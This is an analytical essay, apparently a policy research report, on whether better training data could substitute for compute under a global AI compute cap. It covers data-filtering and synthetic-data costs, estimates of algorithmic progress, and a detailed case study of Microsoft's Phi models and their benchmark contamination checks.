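Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have probably yielded a gain of less than 10×, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient use of the hardware and 8× from better data. The 8× is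 a guess, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models, but it is of the same order as Patel and Han's 12.0×.

A commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested only a few of more than 40 innovations. The commenter also noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, used about a tenth of the compute of two families of open models from 2023 but matched their score on a common-sense test, and took this as a sign of algorithmic know-how that DeepMind had not published. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody outside DeepMind can distinguish between them without a training run that changes only the data.

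Some gains cannot be divided between data and algorithms. Problems with checkable answers were of little use for reinforcement learning until researchers found methods that could learn from them, and those methods would do little without the problems. Under a cap on computing power, however, developers would already have the methods and could keep adding problems.

### Why the level of the cap matters

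When compute stops growing, so do the gains from algorithms that depend on scale. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated the size of this effect in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), using the first version of the Gundlach figures. By its estimate, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew with the trend, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

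Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as training runs. Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would work better than such estimates imply. A cap may work better still if mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, also gain from scale. Gundlach's team credited these designs with a constant 2× advantage, but Forethought cites one study that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the advantage grew with scale.

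A cap would also make such algorithms harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose benefits grow with scale can show only modest gains in small runs, so researchers may not recognise its value until they have used a lot of compute on it.

Data selection appears to follow the opposite pattern. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, unfiltered text overtook filtered text sooner in larger models. It overtook all five filtered versions in models with at least 330 million parameters, but seemed unlikely ever to overtake four of them in a model with 15 million. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

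If Patel and Han's largest runs used 20 tokens per parameter, their models had about 300 million parameters. At the same ratio, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use a model roughly 300 times larger. It would probably gain less than 12.0× from the same change of dataset, but nobody has measured how much less. The 10× claimed for DCLM-Baseline suggests that the gain from data selection remains large up to 10²² FLOP, although that claim rests on different tests and a different baseline.

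The case for data as the main source of progress is therefore strongest under a tight cap, where strict data selection helps most and algorithms that depend on scale help least. A tight cap would also leave developers with the weakest models. Under a cap near the size of today's largest training runs, developers would keep most of the Transformer's benefit and gain less from data selection.

Other kinds of data may not follow this pattern. Epoch AI's review raises the possibility that developers could make rapid progress by building better reinforcement learning (RL) environments, without larger training runs. But Forethought thinks RL probably works badly below a certain scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it. If so, a tight cap would make RL environments less useful, even as it made web filters more useful.

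Past gains from data may also be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have so far improved their data by moving it closer to the best that humans produce, for example by discarding bad web pages or paying experts for demonstrations. To go beyond that level, they would have to create examples better than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be harder but not impossible, since reinforcement learning can already produce some data of that quality. It adds that developers have been approaching the human level in many fields for some time, and if progress in those fields has not slowed, the added difficulty probably has only a small effect.

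## How much compute does data research itself need?

Finding and producing better data takes compute, so a cap could limit data research as well as training. It would often still leave enough compute for work on existing text. The experiments behind one leading public web dataset took roughly 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. Producing synthetic data can take much more compute, sometimes more than training a model on it.

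### Scoring documents

Scoring each document with a classifier takes less compute than any other step. Running a model on a token takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for training, so a classifier with 100 million parameters could process 15 trillion tokens using about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of educational web pages. Its developers had a large model grade 450,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and ran it over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, a larger web dataset. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article by Maximilian Idahl, puts the compute used for this scoring and filtering at about 6,000 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for an hour).

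According to the article, developers should use much larger classifiers because a single score per document can shape the whole dataset. A classifier with 7 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for the same text. It isn't clear that the extra compute would help. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers in *DataComp-LM*, and a very simple one based on short word sequences performed best, provided that they chose its examples of good and bad text carefully.

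### Comparing datasets with small training runs

Choosing a filter usually takes more compute than applying it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team used about 80,000 H100-hours to train more than 70 models to test their choices. For each version of the data, they trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on different random samples and averaged their scores. Most tests of filters used about 28 billion tokens, or 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, per model. Some other tests used 350 billion tokens per model.

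These ablations showed that a sensible-looking step could do harm. Removing duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots of the web barely improved the data, although the team had expected it to help. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, and contained more advertisements and keyword lists. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better and left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

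Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments at five standard sizes. The smallest size takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 26 H100-hours, and the largest 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 7,300 H100-hours. Except at the smallest size, an H100 performs roughly 1 to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour in these runs. At that rate, FineWeb's 80,000 H100-hours come to about 10²³ FLOP.

All but the largest of the five sizes fall below Scher and colleagues' approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. A budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month would be much tighter. A developer could run four tests of 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP each month, but one standard test with a 7-billion-parameter model would use almost six months' budget.

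Small tests are useful only if they identify the data that will work best in the final run. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods at several model sizes. Scores from models with about 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores from 7-billion-parameter models, and scores from 3-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.98.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this more thoroughly by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model with 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the compute, predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better for the same compute. Accuracy also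 depended on the subject. On two programming tests, small models became useful predictors once the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, but the same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

The largest runs in *DataDecide* used 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. Smaller runs favour stricter filters, so a small test may pick one that is too strict for the final run. *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier* (Morcos, 2026) recommends tests that use 50 to 100 times less compute than the final run. Morcos runs DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and the main evidence for the recommendation is that two smaller models correctly indicated the performance of one larger model. Under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, each test would take 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP, so ten tests would use 10–20% as much compute as the final run. The same tests would be a less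 reliable guide to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a cap makes data research easier in this respect.

Counting FLOP can also understate the hardware that experiments need. *DataDecide* took about 820,000 H100-hours, but its 75 full-length runs at the largest size account for only about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 50,000 H100-hours at the rates above. Much of the difference probably comes from small runs that use chips inefficiently and from evaluating more than 30,000 saved versions of the models.

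### Writing synthetic data

The compute needed to generate synthetic text depends mainly on the size of the model that writes it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used models of different sizes to rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. They then trained new models on equal parts of rewritten and ordinary web text.

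Using a model with more than about 1 billion parameters to rewrite training text brought no consistent benefit. A model trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter averaged 15.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 14.8 when the text came from a 27-billion-parameter rewriter in the same family. The pattern held for trained models of up to 6.2 billion parameters. However, one elaborate prompt, with a planning step before the rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter.

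A team mostly from Hugging Face used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 H100-hours. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 hours because its developers used a 70-billion-parameter model. But Hugging Face says that finding the FinePhrase recipe took 90 experiments and 12.7 GPU-years, or about 111,000 GPU-hours. It adds that larger models are probably worth the extra compute for hard problems in reasoning, mathematics and code, where developers need fewer tokens but better ones.

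Developers must also check the synthetic data. A program can check some mathematics and code with little compute, but the quality of ordinary text is harder to judge. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two models and found complete solutions for all of Qwen 3's problems but only 68% of SmolLM2's. Yet SmolLM2's text made better training data, probably because it was more varied. A check for complete solutions would have favoured Qwen 3, so developers still need ablations.

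The table shows how long some of these projects would take on 16 H100s, Scher and colleagues' limit for unmonitored sites. Trinity is a family of models from Arcee AI, trained on 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. The figures for FineWeb-Edu and Trinity come from Idahl's article.

| Work | H100-hours | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and filtering for FineWeb-Edu | 6,000 | 16 days |
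| Writing FinePhrase | 14,700 | 5 weeks |
| Ablations for FineWeb | 80,000 | 7 months |
| Writing REWIRE | 352,000 | 2.5 years |
| All of *DataDecide* | 820,000 | 6 years |
| Writing Trinity's synthetic data | over 1,000,000 | over 7 years |

A tight hardware cap would therefore leave filtering practical but make large synthetic datasets very slow to produce, unless small writers were good enough.

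### A worked budget

Suppose a teacher model with 10 billion active parameters generates 10¹² tokens, and a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter student model on them once. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²² FLOP, and training the student takes 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, about twice as much.

If the developer throws away three of every four samples, the teacher model must generate 4 × 10¹² tokens. This takes 8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly twice as much as training. Checking every sample with a model as large as the teacher would take another 8 × 10²² FLOP. If only one sample in twenty were good enough, as might happen with hard problems, generation alone would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

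In general, the ratio of writing compute to training compute is

kT / 3rN

T is the teacher's active parameters and N is the student's parameters. The teacher generates k samples for each one kept, and r is the number of times each kept token is used in training, across all passes and models. In the example where three quarters of the samples are thrown away, k = 4 and r = 1, so the ratio of generation compute to training compute is 1.9. If five models train on the same dataset, the ratio falls to 0.38, and generation's share of the combined compute falls from 66% to 28%. Using a 1-billion-parameter teacher would lower the ratio about as much as sharing the data among ten models.

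The formula leaves out the compute that a teacher uses to read source documents. To write the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase, the teacher had to read about 350 billion tokens of web pages four times, once for each format, or 1.4 trillion tokens in all. Reading therefore took nearly three times as much compute as writing.

Reusing datasets benefits developers who share data or release several models. If a cap on each training run didn't count the compute used to generate data, a developer could put a large amount of compute into one dataset and use it to improve many models. But datasets become less useful as facts change and as test questions leak into them.

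### The case for spending 80% on data

In the 2026 position paper *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl argues that open language model projects should devote at least 80% of their compute to data. The argument starts from compute multipliers of 6× to 9× for better data.

If a project would need compute C with ordinary data, a multiplier of m frees up to C − C/m to spend on data without exceeding that budget. As a share of C, that is

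1 − 1/m

The share is 83% for m = 6 and 89% for m = 9. Idahl recommends 80% to leave a margin, and adds that data keeps its value longer than a model, which newer models may surpass within months.

This formula gives the most compute a project could use on data before it would have done better with ordinary data, not the best amount to use. A project that puts 80% of its compute into data and gets a 6× multiplier trains with the equivalent of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 times its total compute. If it could get the same multiplier with 2% of its compute, the equivalent would be 5.9 times.

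The best share of the compute budget for data depends on how quickly m rises as more compute goes to data. If data already gets 80% of the budget, moving one more percentage point from training to data helps only if it raises m by about 5%, compared with about 1% if data gets 2%.

Idahl's own evidence suggests that some large gains take little compute. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* bases its recommendation partly on FineWeb-Edu's 7.9× multiplier, and estimates that the whole FineWeb-Edu project used about 1.6% as much compute as a training run of 5 million GPU-hours. The article takes this as a sign that developers spend too little compute on data. That may well be true, but a large gain from the first 1.6% does not show that the further increase to 80% would be worthwhile.

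The best evidence for using a lot of compute on data comes from SYNTH, a synthetic dataset based on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Its developers reported using about 95% of their compute on data and needing 10 to 50 times fewer training tokens. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained models on several public datasets, the model trained on SYNTH scored 10.0 on a general set of benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the one trained on Li and colleagues' filtered web text. Those benchmarks may understate SYNTH's value, because it was designed for reasoning in small models.

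The multipliers are also measured against different baselines. BeyondWeb, a synthetic dataset from DatologyAI, has a reported multiplier of 7.7× over raw web text. But developers can already download good filtered text for free, and Niklaus and colleagues found that two of BeyondWeb's rewriting prompts did no better than that text. Idahl acknowledges that multipliers from different studies may not be comparable. A developer whose compute is capped has good reason to devote a larger share of its compute to data than the few percent that FineWeb-Edu took, particularly if it can reuse the results, but the evidence does not support 80% as a general rule.

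### What past innovations cost to develop

Data research competes with other ways of saving compute, and Barnett provides the best comparison of how much compute each kind of research needs. Barnett lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and, where possible, estimated the speed of the hardware.

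Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Nine took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed no full training run. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

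Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continued, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But these researchers had plentiful compute and might have managed with less.

Barnett's appendix gives a figure for each innovation, which makes it possible to compare categories.

| Category | Innovations | Under 10²¹ FLOP | Under 10²² FLOP | Most expensive, in FLOP |
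|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Model architecture | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Cheaper calculation | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Training across many chips | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 × 10²² |
| Training methods | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 × 10²³ |

Data innovations appear to need about as much compute as changes to architecture, but the two of the four that needed the least are methods of splitting text into tokens, which have little to do with data quality. The other two are removing duplicate lines, which needed 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and finishing training on high-quality data, which needed 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. Two cases are too few to establish a typical compute requirement, but they don't suggest that data research needs unusually little. Methods for training across many chips took the fewest operations, although some needed hundreds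 of H100s to test. A tight hardware cap would block that work, but developers under such a cap would also have little use for those methods.

The figure of 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP for Li and colleagues' paper is probably too low for the whole project. Their final model alone took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and testing ten curation methods with 7-billion-parameter models would add nearly 6 × 10²².

Barnett acknowledges several other gaps. The catalogue leaves out post-training, secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the earlier research behind each innovation, and later work to confirm that it still helped in larger models. Some papers gave too little information for an estimate, and developers tend to cite their own work, so the list may not be representative.

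The most serious gap is that papers rarely report failed experiments. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that published training accounts show only what worked. Barnett's totals are therefore lower bounds on the compute researchers used, although more careful researchers might have needed less. Even a large undercount would not overturn the main result. Based on the published totals, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP per project would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations. If true compute use was ten times higher, and the negligible totals remained small, the cap would still have allowed 14.

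## What do Microsoft's Phi models show about data replacing compute?

Phi is a series of small language models that Microsoft has released since 2023. The company trained them mainly on strictly filtered text and text generated by larger models, and they often matched models many times their size on tests of reasoning. This is good evidence that data can replace compute for some skills. But training the larger models also took compute, and Microsoft increased Phi's own training compute about two-thousandfold between phi-1 and phi-4.

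### phi-1 and its textbooks

The first model, phi-1, writes short Python functions. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of the code on the web teaches programming badly because it depends on other files, only sets options, or lacks explanation. The researchers wanted training data as clear and balanced as a good textbook.

To filter existing code, Microsoft's researchers started with more than 35 billion tokens of Python from two public collections. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 samples by how useful each would be to a student learning to program. An existing code model then converted each sample into a list of numbers summarising its content, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4's grade from those numbers. Filtering all the Python code with this classifier left about 6 billion tokens.

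The team had GPT-3.5 write just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Language models tend to repeat the same lesson, so the team varied the topic and intended reader in the prompts for textbook passages, and the function name in the prompts for exercises.

The filter helped even without the new text. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, even after about 200 billion tokens. With filtered code, the model reached 17.7% in three eighths as many training steps. Adding the textbooks raised the score to 20.1%.

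The full phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and processed about 51 billion tokens, which took eight A100 chips just under four days. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 1.3 billion × 51 billion, or about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It scored 29% on HumanEval after pretraining on the filtered code and textbooks, and 50.6% after seven more hours of training on the exercises. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, used about 230 times as much compute and scored 33.6%, or 40.8% with a special prompt.

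### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge. Its model, phi-1.5, kept phi-1's architecture. The team generated about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text from 20,000 chosen topics, and this text made up 80% of the 150 billion tokens that phi-1.5 processed in training. Phi-1.5 beat Meta's Llama-7B on most of the tests, with about 1,500 A100-hours of training compared with more than 80,000 for Llama-7B.

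The team also trained two other models of the same size, one only on filtered web text and code and the other on a mix of web and synthetic text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the web model scored below 3%, phi-1.5 scored 40.2% and the mixed model scored 44.6%. The differences were much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where they scored 30.9%, 37.6% and 37.9% respectively. The mixed model processed twice as many tokens as phi-1.5, so its small lead may not come from the web text.

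phi-2 had 2.7 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens of synthetic and web text on 96 A100s over 14 days. Microsoft's *Phi-2* announcement credits the data, but also a technique for transferring what phi-1.5 had learned into the larger model. According to the announcement, phi-2 outperformed Llama 2 70B, a model about 25 times larger, in coding and mathematics. The accompanying table supports this for coding (53.7 against 38.3) but not for mathematics (61.1 against 64.1).

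Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training in two phases. The first used mostly filtered web text, and the second combined even more strictly filtered web text with synthetic text. Microsoft also tried to match the data to the size of the model, removing facts such as the result of a particular football match to leave a small model more capacity for reasoning. The approach worked less well as the models grew. Going from 3.8 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the MMLU score by 6.9 points, but doubling to 14 billion added only 2.3. Microsoft suggested that the data mixture still needed adjusting for the largest model.

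phi-4 kept the 14-billion-parameter size and nearly the same architecture. According to Microsoft's *phi-4* model card, it processed 9.8 trillion tokens on 1,920 H100s over 21 days. That is about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the training compute of GPT-3 and about four fifths of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | HumanEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
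|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 (2023) | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 50.6 | – |
| phi-1.5 (2023) | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| phi-2 (2023) | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| phi-3-mini (2024) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 58.5 | 68.8 |
| phi-3-medium (2024) | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 4.0 × 10²³ | 62.2 | 78.0 |
| phi-4 (2024) | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 8.2 × 10²³ | 82.6 | 84.8 |

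Microsoft did not test all the models the same way, so small differences between rows mean little. The series improved as both its data and its compute grew, so the table cannot separate their effects.

Phi-4 used only twice as much compute as phi-3-medium but scored much higher. Its score was 80.4%, up from 44.6%, on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 56.1%, up from 31.2%, on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Doubling compute would not normally produce gains that large, so most of the improvement probably came from better data and post-training. Post-training may have contributed more than pretraining, because phi-4 led by only 8.9 points on MATH before post-training, although Microsoft tested the models differently at that stage.

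### How Microsoft made phi-4's synthetic data

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset. Most began with "seeds", passages from web pages, books and code repositories. The team looked for pages of educational value, then split them into passages and scored each one for its facts and reasoning.

The team also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. It discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, it treated the most common answer as correct.

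Models then turned the seeds into exercises, discussions and reasoning problems. In one procedure, a model drafted an exercise, criticised the draft and rewrote it, sometimes more than once. For programming, a model took existing code and wrote an instruction that might have produced it. The team kept the instruction and code only if a model given the instruction could produce closely matching code. The team also ran tests on synthetic code.

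Synthetic text made up 40% of the tokens in phi-4's pretraining, and direct rewrites of web pages made up another 15%. These shares are high partly because of repetition. Synthetic text and rewrites were only about 18% of the unique tokens, but phi-4 went through the synthetic text nearly 14 times and the ordinary web text about once. Repetition usually helps less after about four passes, but in Microsoft's smaller tests, 12 passes over synthetic text gave better MMLU scores than four passes supplemented with fresh web text.

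People still wrote much of the material these methods depended on. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and that small errors in a seed could badly damage the text models generated from it.

### Reasoning models

In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues improved phi-4 using a newer teacher model, OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected more than 1.4 million prompts and had o3-mini answer them with long, step-by-step reasoning. They selected problems at the edge of phi-4's ability. To estimate the difficulty of problems without verified solutions, they treated a strong model's most common answer as correct and measured how often a weaker model agreed with it.

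Fine-tuning on these answers raised phi-4's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points on two mathematics tests and by 30 to 60 points on planning and puzzle tasks that the training had not targeted. A second version, phi-4-reasoning-plus, added reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. It was more accurate in mathematics than the first but wrote about 1.5 times as many tokens. Both versions came close to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on a 2025 mathematics competition. The team warned that on this small test, a model's five-run average can change by 5 to 10 points when the runs are repeated.

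The method also worked for a smaller model. According to NVIDIA, Microsoft trained Phi-4-Mini on 5 trillion tokens using 1,024 A100s over 14 days. In *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft found that fine-tuning the model on reasoning from a stronger model raised its score on a competition mathematics test from 10.0% to 43.3%. Training it further to prefer better answers to worse ones raised the score to 50.0%.

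VentureBeat reported that Microsoft trained a later release, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, on about 200 billion tokens of multimodal data (such as images with text), one fifth as much as its competitors used. That count excludes the trillions of tokens Microsoft had already used to train the underlying language model.

### The compute behind the teachers

The compute figures for Phi also leave out the training of its teacher models. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's textbooks, at 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. If GPT-3.5 took at least as much compute to train as GPT-3, it took nearly 800 times as much as phi-1.

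Generating the synthetic data also took compute. A model with 175 billion parameters uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so generating roughly 1.2 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is as much as training phi-1 took, and including it would halve phi-1's 230-fold advantage over StarCoder. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4o, the main teacher model.

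Microsoft had no reason to count the compute used to train the teacher models, because OpenAI had already trained them for other purposes. A developer under a global cap could also use any strong model that already existed, unless the agreement prohibited that, but no stronger teacher would be trained. If phi-4 only copied its teacher's abilities, the method would stop working once student models matched the best existing models.

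Abdin, Eldan and colleagues argue that phi-4 did more than copy its teacher, GPT-4o. It beat GPT-4o on GPQA (56.1% against 50.6%) and on MATH (80.4% against 74.6%). Their methods plausibly explain this, because taking the most common of many answers, or running code against tests, can produce training data better than a typical single answer from the teacher. But phi-4 trailed GPT-4o on the other eleven tests in the comparison, including Microsoft's own. A student model seems most likely to surpass its teacher in mathematics and science, where answers are easier to check.

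Phi-4-reasoning suggests that access to better teacher models still matters. Within months, Microsoft got large further gains from the same base model by training it on reasoning from o3-mini. The resulting models also wrote much longer answers, so the newer teacher was not the only change, but a developer with only GPT-4o would have had no such reasoning examples to train on.

### Weak factual knowledge

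Phi models do worse on factual recall than their reasoning scores would suggest. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0, compared with 7.6 for phi-3-medium, 20.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 39.4 for GPT-4o.

Microsoft replied that the score was misleading. During post-training, it had taught phi-4 to decline questions it probably couldn't answer. SimpleQA gives no credit for declining, so a model that guesses and is nearly always wrong can score higher than one that declines. Before post-training, phi-4 had scored higher than Qwen 2.5 14B, a Chinese model of similar size that scored 5.4. Microsoft's reply explains why phi-4 scored below phi-3, but not why it scored so much further below GPT-4o. Microsoft says small models such as phi-4 can answer only 5–10% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

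Model size is part of the cause, since a small model has less room to store facts, but the training data also contributes. In an experiment for phi-4, Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text and compared it with phi-3-medium, which is about the same size. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When web rewrites replaced half of the synthetic text, the TriviaQA deficit fell to 7.7 points. Microsoft therefore kept ordinary web text in phi-4's training data, although mixtures with more synthetic text had slightly better average scores.

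Microsoft points out that a search engine can supply many of the facts a model lacks. A developer who mainly wants a model to solve mathematics problems or write code may accept weak factual knowledge in exchange for using less compute. But because of this weakness, a compute multiplier based on reasoning tests overstates how much compute the data saves overall.

### Did the models learn the tests?

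Synthetic exercises may also resemble benchmark questions, which would raise scores without making a model more capable. To check this for phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the exercises and HumanEval, and found only four matches, all accidental. They then removed about 40% of the exercises for resembling HumanEval problems in meaning or structure, and retrained the model. Its score fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%.

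The same experiment suggests that phi-1's lead over StarCoder on HumanEval came from problems that resembled its training data. By the broadest definition of similarity, 48 of the 164 problems had no close match in the exercises. On those, the original phi-1 solved 29.2% and StarCoder 31.2%. The team also had colleagues write 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, although the paper describes phi-1's score as significantly higher. On unfamiliar problems, better data therefore let phi-1 match but not beat StarCoder, which used 230 times as much training compute.

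Outside researchers tested phi-2 in a similar way. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that annotators wrote with the intention of matching the difficulty of GSM8K. A model that had learned to reason should do about equally well on both. phi-2 scored 56.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on GSM1k, and the researchers named Phi among the model families that showed signs of overfitting, meaning they had adapted too closely to the original test.

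But Google's Gemma 7B dropped slightly more than phi-2, by 7.7 points compared with 7.4, while Llama 2 70B dropped only 2.2. On the new problems, phi-2 scored within about two points of Llama 2 70B, which has about 26 times as many parameters. Overfitting inflated phi-2's score, but it explains only a small part of how well the model did for its size.

When Microsoft released phi-2, it acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data, and reported similar results on private tests. For phi-4, it removed training text that shared long sequences of words with benchmarks, but conceded that this can miss rephrased questions. It also tested phi-4 on the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024, which took place after the training data was collected. phi-4 scored higher than much larger models, except those that reason at length before answering. This is strong evidence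 that phi-4 did not simply memorise answers in mathematics, but it does not show whether the same is true of other subjects.

### Controlled tests of synthetic data

Phi differs from other companies' models in architecture and training methods as well as data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues compared types of data by using one procedure to train more than 1,000 models on web text, rephrased web text, model-written textbooks and mixtures of these. The experiments took over 100,000 GPU-hours.

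Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text. But with large training sets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbook-style text on its own gave notably higher loss in many subjects, especially with small training sets.

The two teams measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with phi-1.5's success. Li, Bubeck and colleagues tested common sense, mathematics and programming, while Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted many kinds of text. Textbooks may teach reasoning efficiently but leave out much of what a model needs to predict ordinary writing. Microsoft's results for TriviaQA fit this explanation.

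The 5- to 10-fold gain is a better guide to what a developer with limited compute could expect than the 230-fold difference between phi-1 and StarCoder. The gain is still large, although it doesn't count the compute needed to rephrase the text. Niklaus and colleagues found that small rewriters generally did as well as large ones, so this method may not need a powerful teacher. The quality of Phi's reasoning data, however, depends on whether the model that writes it can solve the problems.

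Kang and colleagues also looked for model collapse, a loss of quality in models trained on other models' output. They found no sign of it with rephrased text at foreseeable scales, but mixtures containing textbook-style text showed patterns that theories of collapse predict. They tested only one round of such training. A developer without access to new, stronger teacher models might train each model on text from the one before, and errors could accumulate over several rounds.

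### Small models by choice

Microsoft was under no compute cap when it developed Phi. It kept the models small so that they would be cheap and fast to use. phi-3-mini can run on a phone, and Microsoft's *Phi open model family* page recommends the models for applications that need quick responses. The series therefore provides some evidence that data can replace compute, but none about whether scarce compute pushes research toward data. Microsoft also used more compute for nearly every new model, so Phi does not show how much data alone could have improved the models.

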